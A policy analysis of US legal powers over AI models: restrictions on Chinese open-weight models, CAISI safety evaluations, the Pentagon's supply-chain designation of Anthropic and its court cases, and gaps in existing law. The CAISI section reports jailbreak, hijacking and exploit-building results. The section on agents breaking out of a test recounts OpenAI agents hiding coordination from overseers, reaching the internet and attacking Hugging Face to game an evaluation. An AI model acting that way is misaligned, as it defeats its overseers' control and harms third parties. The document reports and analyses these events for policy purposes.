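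The No Adversarial AI Act would extend a ban based on country of origin to all executive agencies. Jamison (2025), in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools*, names Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters as its sponsors. They and their House allies introduced it on 25 June 2025. The FASCSA council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed by then.

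On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees again urged the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Congress might address this gap in the next defence act, whose final text was still unpublished in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that three China measures are attached to the act, but these concern chips and chipmaking equipment, not the use of Chinese models.

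### How Commerce could ban a model from the market

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS) from foreign adversaries, a group that includes China and Russia. Under 15 CFR part 791, a transaction is covered if it meets these conditions:

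- Someone under US jurisdiction acquires, imports, transfers, installs, deals in or uses the technology.
- A foreign country or national has an interest in it, for instance through a contract.
- Its designer, developer, manufacturer or supplier is owned or controlled by a foreign adversary, or subject to its jurisdiction or direction.

To block a covered transaction, Commerce must also find an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic harm to infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

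An American cloud company that hosts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, probably meets the three conditions. The company uses the model, and Moonshot is subject to Chinese law. Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with it, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. That gives Moonshot a clear interest. The foreign interest is harder to show for a model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose licence lets anyone use it without further dealings with the developer.

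Commerce can act against one supplier or write a rule for a whole class of technology. In a case against one supplier, it reviews the transactions, consults other agencies and sends the parties an initial decision. They have 30 days to contest it or offer safeguards. Commerce then allows the transactions, allows them with conditions or prohibits them, normally within 180 days of starting the review.

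Commerce used this procedure in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, in a case it had opened in 2021. It reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. Just Security suggests that Commerce could designate Moonshot in the same way if the company has ties to the Chinese security services.

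The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 is the precedent for a general rule. The Commerce Department asked for comments in March 2024, proposed the rule in September and finished it four months later. The rule bans certain connectivity and automated-driving software with Chinese or Russian links starting in model year 2027, and certain connectivity hardware with such links starting in model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must file declarations that they comply. A similar rule for AI could require cloud companies to certify that they do not use models from listed countries for specified tasks, such as running power stations.

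But the connected-vehicle rule is an awkward precedent for open-weight models, because Commerce generally excluded open-source software from it unless a company had modified the software for its own proprietary use. Commerce would have to explain why it should treat downloadable weights more strictly than downloadable code.

The Berman Amendment, which protects informational materials from restrictions under IEEPA, is a further obstacle. It would make a ban on importing finished weights harder to defend than a ban on routing prompts to servers in China. Under the First Amendment, a ban justified by a model's political answers would be more vulnerable than one justified by where users' data goes. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on the government's concern about data collection to uphold a law forcing the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the market. In *Lamont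 v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that burdened Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post.

The Commerce Department circulated draft ICTS rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who opposed new regulation stopped both the rules and a plan to make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. In November 2026 the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites.

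Officials have also considered using BIS's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list controls what Americans send to a company, so listing a company would not by itself forbid Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already on the list, yet the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models.

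### What CAISI found

CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, has supplied most of the government's published technical evidence. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

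Later Chinese models were stronger and, in some respects, safer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing, which estimates both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

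CAISI then rescaled the results so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves half the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points below it solves about 9 per cent. On this scale GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. National Law Review reports that in May CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

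The gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

PortBench is probably the most informative of the three about general ability, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private, so its questions are unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

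CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open models but not as long as closed American models. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The assessment did not test for censorship.

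CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and its safeguards did not block exploit development, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. After the testers gave it initial access to a simulated, deliberately vulnerable company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

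These results concern different risks from those in the DHS order. DHS mostly objected to DeepSeek's hosted service, which collects personal data and sends prompts to servers in China. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so its tests could not show whether Z.ai's service leaks data. The tests do show that resistance to hijacking varies between Chinese models. An agency choosing a model for an email agent would learn more from a hijacking score than from the developer's nationality.

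### Copies already downloaded

Commerce could stop American cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3 and block traffic to Moonshot's servers, but it could not recall the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Executive Order 13873 covers "use", so Commerce could in principle forbid people from running those copies. Large companies would mostly obey. But officials cannot see what a private server is running, and a company can fine-tune a model and rename the result.

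The Kaspersky ban worked better against existing copies because Commerce also stopped the company from sending updates to American customers. Antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. A downloaded model keeps working just as well without them, although newer models gradually make it less attractive.

A market ban would also do little to stop criminals. GLM-5.2's compliance with requests to build exploits and Kimi K3's weak safeguards matter most when the user is an attacker, who would ignore the ban or run the model abroad. A ban would mainly affect lawful users, so the case for it depends on how the model might harm those users.

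### Users or domestic vendors

David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that those laboratories or their allies proposed such a ban every few months. Many American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, so the closed laboratories would profit from a ban. Airbnb runs customer service on Qwen, and Cursor built its own coding model on a version of Kimi. American open-weight models include Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the House committees concluded that they did not yet match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

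Supporters of restrictions answer that running a model on American hardware stops data from going to China but does not change the model. Just Security cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws. It adds that Microsoft, the only large cloud provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, now leaves customers to evaluate the safety of such models themselves. A small business may therefore be relying on safety checks that nobody has done.

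The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker for seven months. Their report did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. This is weak evidence that the models are safe, because a hidden flaw might not have caused harm yet or might be hard to trace to the model.

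Another argument for a ban is that it would reduce dependence on China, but this applies less to open weights than to most imports. The Chinese government could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it could not disable a copy already downloaded in the United States. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a customer in Paris might reasonably consider a downloaded Chinese model more dependable than a closed American one.

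The published evidence supports keeping Chinese-hosted services away from government data and being cautious about Chinese models in critical infrastructure. It does not yet support banning private companies from self-hosting Chinese models. Such a ban would help American vendors more than most users. Just Security proposes that the government first publish tests for hijacking, hidden backdoors and political bias, and apply them to models from every country. If a Chinese model were banned while an American model with the same weaknesses stayed on sale, customers would have good reason to suspect that the ban was protecting the American model's maker.

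## Excluding a domestic developer as a supply-chain risk

The law that officials used to exclude DeepSeek also applies to American suppliers. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used it, together with an older statute, against Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The government had never before publicly designated an American company a supply-chain risk under these statutes, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic challenged both designations, winning one case and losing the other.

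### The two statutes

Congress passed what became 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared that enemies could tamper with equipment the Pentagon bought through global supply chains. It added 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 as part of FASCSA. The DeepSeek orders came under a different part of that Act, which involves a council of agencies. Section 4713 lets an agency head act alone on that agency's purchases.

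| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, after officials identify a "significant" supply-chain risk |
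| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Required, with an explanation of why less intrusive measures would not work | Required |
| Challenge in court | Lawsuit in a federal district court | Petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Reach over contractors | Technology supplied for the Pentagon's national security systems, including by subcontractors | Products that contractors supply or use in performing the agency's contracts |

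Neither statute lets the Pentagon control a contractor's unrelated business. A shipbuilder could still use an excluded product to design a civilian ferry.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had used Claude for months under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks over a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace those terms with a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Under such a clause, the law alone limits what the military may do with a model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI.

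Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans well enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

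On 24 February Hegseth delivered the ultimatum that included the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly rejected it two days later. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

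The formal justification came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the risk in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth made the designations under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

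### The ruling on section 3252

Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the two public directives. Judge Rita Lin blocked them temporarily on 26 March and ruled for the company on almost all its claims on 27 August.

She first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The government argued that it had acted because of a contract dispute and would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. But the Pentagon had used Claude under the same two limits without raising any supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. Michael also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

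Judge Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. A response could have corrected a basic mistake by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was distrust of the company.

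Judge Lin read the statute's terms "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as describing covert attacks, which does not fit a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped the step of explaining to Congress why less intrusive measures would not work, and it relied on a risk assessment from Michael when its own regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

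Judge Lin said that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and she did not order it to keep buying Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling on section 4713

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

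In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On the majority's reading, training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation because it shapes how the product works, whether or not Anthropic intends any harm.

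Judge Katsas then explained why the Pentagon could treat this as a security risk. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

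The evidence in the California case makes both examples look weak. The refusals the government cited there came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

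The two courts also described Anthropic's power over its models differently. Judge Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Judge Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both judges can be right if the danger comes from future versions, since Anthropic cannot change an installed model but could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon would probably find most such refusals in testing, though it might miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

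The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, the National Law Review reports. It held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections afterwards. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The department had kept doing business with Anthropic despite the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. Judge Lin probably reached a different result partly because she was also reviewing the public directives, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology.

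Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, whereas Anthropic had built its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

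Judge Henderson's reading is more convincing, although the majority has a good textual argument. Congress already had section 3252 as a model, yet in 2018 it wrote "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". But the majority's reading leaves the definition with almost no limits. The National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off non-paying customers, or one that can send out updates. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so every one could meet the definition. Only the required national security findings would then protect a developer, and courts rarely second-guess those.

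### What is in force

The two rulings leave the measures against Anthropic in different positions.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin barred the agencies that had acted on it from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic | Set aside |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside |
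| Designation under section 4713 | In force |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may buy Claude but do not have to. Newsmax notes that section 4713 could lead to an exclusion across the civilian government after an interagency review.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court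 to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The government had also appealed Judge Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Any appeal of her August judgment would go there too. In mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described that judgment as a win for Anthropic in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but warned that contractors using Anthropic's models faced legal risk unless the company also won in Washington.

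Contractors may find it hard to tell how far the ban extends. The standard clause prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". A missile maker cannot use Claude to write guidance software for the Pentagon, but it is less clear whether the company can use payroll software that includes Claude, or give engineers the same Claude-based tools for military and civilian work. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. For those companies, the result would be much the same as the ban on commercial dealings that the government conceded it had no power to impose.

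### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon's main argument is that no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no such power over Amodei. Michael welcomed the September ruling by saying that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

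The argument also has practical force, because a commander who relies on an AI system has to know that it will work. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, that arrangement would be unworkable during an attack.

But these are reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so, and Hegseth told the company that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns. He could have ended the relationship without calling Anthropic a security threat. The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. This is a real problem, but the Pentagon could have solved much of it by requiring those contractors to use only models available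 for all lawful uses.

### Penalising safety limits

The dispute also matters to developers who have no interest in military policy. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

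Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse requests to make pathogens more contagious, and a military laboratory wants that help for vaccine research. The refusal could count as manipulation under the September ruling, though the defence secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. A sensible secretary would ask for a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic had already provided for other national security work. But the developer could not count on that, and might weaken the safeguard for all users to avoid the risk of exclusion.

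Exclusion is a serious financial threat, though Anthropic has survived it. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026, but Judge Katsas noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. The same measures would do much more damage to a smaller developer that depended on military customers. Rivals that accept the "all lawful uses" clause gain business from the exclusion, so the Pentagon is rewarding developers for leaving limits on military use out of their contracts.

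The broad reading of section 4713 could occasionally make the government safer. If careless training gave a model a tendency to insert flaws into the code it writes, section 3252 would probably not apply, because the developer is not an adversary and did not sabotage anything. Section 4713, read broadly, would not require the Pentagon to prove bad intent, so the Pentagon might be able to remove the model quickly. However, this would protect only the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it, and the developer could still sell the model to banks and hospitals.

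Claude Mythos illustrates this limit. Anthropic announced the model in April, a month after the designation, and chose which companies would receive it. The designation gave the Pentagon no say in that choice. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos the same month. When the government decided in June to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, it had to use export controls instead.

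## Testing the powers against five risks

The government used its exclusion and export powers against Anthropic separately. In a real emergency, officials could use several powers at once, so the five cases test them together. We ask four questions about each power: what it applies to, what triggers it, how fast it works and what it lets officials order.

### A foreign service steals closed weights

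One risk is that a foreign intelligence service breaks into an American developer's network and copies the weights of its best model. The White House already accuses China of stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale, partly through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

Export controls apply to the weights, but a thief would ignore the licence requirement, so BIS can only reduce the opportunities for theft, for instance by stopping the developer from placing copies on poorly guarded servers abroad. After a theft, the chip controls make it harder for a Chinese recipient to serve the stolen model to millions of users, though using it for a few cyberattacks would take far fewer chips.

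Officials can make a developer improve security on its own servers through a government contract or a foreign investment review. The Pentagon could require contractors to protect model weights under section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act once it finishes the rules. CFIUS can impose similar conditions if a foreign investor has taken a large enough role in the company, after a review that may last three months. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), officials can ask any developer how it guards its weights but cannot order it to guard them better. A developer with no government contract and no such investor therefore sets its own level of security.

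### An American developer publishes a dangerous model

An American company has trained a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company announces that it will post the weights in two weeks.

BIS could send an is-informed letter within hours, while the weights are still unpublished. The company could invoke the published-information exclusion and the First Amendment. If it posted the weights anyway, BIS could not retrieve the copies. A demand under section 705 could obtain the company's test results before the release date but could not postpone the release. If the company sold models to the Pentagon, a contract could forbid publication, but the Pentagon also buys from companies that publish their weights.

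The White House's voluntary testing framework offers little help. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, it would exclude models that anyone can download. The company would decide whether to publish such a model, and after what tests, unless BIS was willing to defend an untested legal theory.

### Agents break out of a test

The third case has already happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI summarises its investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate one.

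The problem began in training in May, when agents that could not get files they needed left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May some had used the same server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the response still did not understand the significance of the notes.

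In the evaluation, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board on the server and got back onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

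The agents already had a way to work out the hidden strings. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, because they wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had found each string. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public a day later.

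OpenAI made all the important decisions itself. It chose to test the models with reduced safeguards, let the June run continue and restart the evaluations in July. Afterwards it chose to lock down the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on.

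OpenAI also decided who could investigate and on what terms, whereas an investigator with legal powers would not need an invitation. Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at its offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They praise the company's openness and stand by their findings. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

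No federal agency appears to have used a security power in response. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* quoted President Trump as saying of the AI companies, "I don't want to restrict them". On 31 July, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing. Democrats and some of the president's supporters blamed his ties to the industry for the limited response, The Jerusalem Post reported. The framework the White House showed companies in August had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

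The government could have used section 705, which was in force in July and applies even when no foreign party is involved. METR wants independent investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Section 705 allows inspections and sworn testimony, which would provide most of that, but it does not clearly let officials run a company's models.

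Officials would have had to connect the demand with national defence. That would have been easier for a single demand to a Pentagon supplier after an attack than for the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. But section 705 would not have let anyone order OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

The other powers fit this case less well. An export letter could have kept OpenAI's foreign engineers, perhaps including some who were trying to contain the research model, from working on it while American staff kept training it. The Pentagon could have required incident reporting in its contracts with OpenAI or excluded OpenAI's products from its own systems. Neither step would have stopped work on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

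### An American misuses a closed model

A US citizen in Ohio pays for an account with an American developer and uses its model to plan an attack on a local water company. Nothing crosses a border, and no foreign party is involved.

Export controls, including orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, do not apply to this customer. CFIUS has no investment to review, and excluding the developer from government contracts would not close the man's account. Officials could use section 705 to ask developers how often they detect such attempts, but the answers would probably arrive long after this attempt.

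That leaves the developer and ordinary criminal law. The developer decides what its filters block, how closely it checks its customers and when to suspend an account. Executive Order 14409 tells the Justice Department to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, Mondaq notes, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. A use-based rule would not stop a hacker either. If the hacker wanted a nuclear bomb design instead, officials could ask a court for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act.

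### A foreign laboratory publishes a dangerous model

Chip controls and limits on American investment may slow a Beijing laboratory that is developing a model very good at cyberattacks. Once the laboratory posts the model's weights, the US government can restrict only the people and companies under its jurisdiction.

The Commerce Department could use its power over foreign technology to stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. That power covers only technology linked to a foreign adversary, so it would not apply if the laboratory were in Paris. It is also slow to use. Commerce's case against Kaspersky took about three years, and a similar delay here would give anyone who wanted the weights time to download them.

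A ban would also affect defenders. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open-weight model provided a defensive solution during the Hugging Face attack.

### What the powers reach

In the table, "reaches" would mean officials could use the power to prevent or stop the harm, whichever developer was involved. "In part" means the power only produces information, reduces the harm, or depends on a contract, an investor or a disputed reading of the law.

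| Power | Theft of closed weights | American publication of dangerous weights | Agents escaping a test | Misuse by a US citizen | Foreign open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting under DPA section 705 | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Export controls on models | In part | In part | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Export controls on chips | In part | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | In part |
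| Classification and secrecy orders | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Defence contracts and clearances | In part | In part | In part | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Investment rules | In part | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | In part |
| Supplier exclusion | Does not reach | Does not reach | In part | Does not reach | In part |

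No power fully reaches any of the five cases. The two cases with a foreign party account for nine of the 16 partial marks. The three domestic cases account for the other seven, and three of those come from the reporting power, which cannot stop anything. The remaining four depend on a contested export theory or on the developer's choice to sell to the government.

Congress wrote export controls and investment screening to keep foreign rivals from acquiring American technology, and procurement law to protect what the government buys. It dealt with domestic hazards, such as nuclear power stations and new drugs, through separate licensing laws. It has passed no such law for frontier models, so a purely domestic hazard from one often triggers only the reporting power.

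### What a new statute would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The draft would also suspend state laws on model development for three years.

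On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, the same sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure used in the 2023 reporting order. Large developers would have to write and follow a public framework for securing model weights, responding to incidents and making decisions about internal use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

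*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model as "critical safety incidents". Developers would have to report both, even if no border crossing or contract was involved.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). None of the existing powers allows this. Defying such an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

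It is less clear that the secretary could have used this power against OpenAI in July. PolicyRisk's summary defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe no harm on that scale. The secretary could have argued that agents able to take over a well-defended company's servers might next have reached a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could have replied that the agents were only trying to pass a test. The duty to report a loss of control would have applied more clearly.

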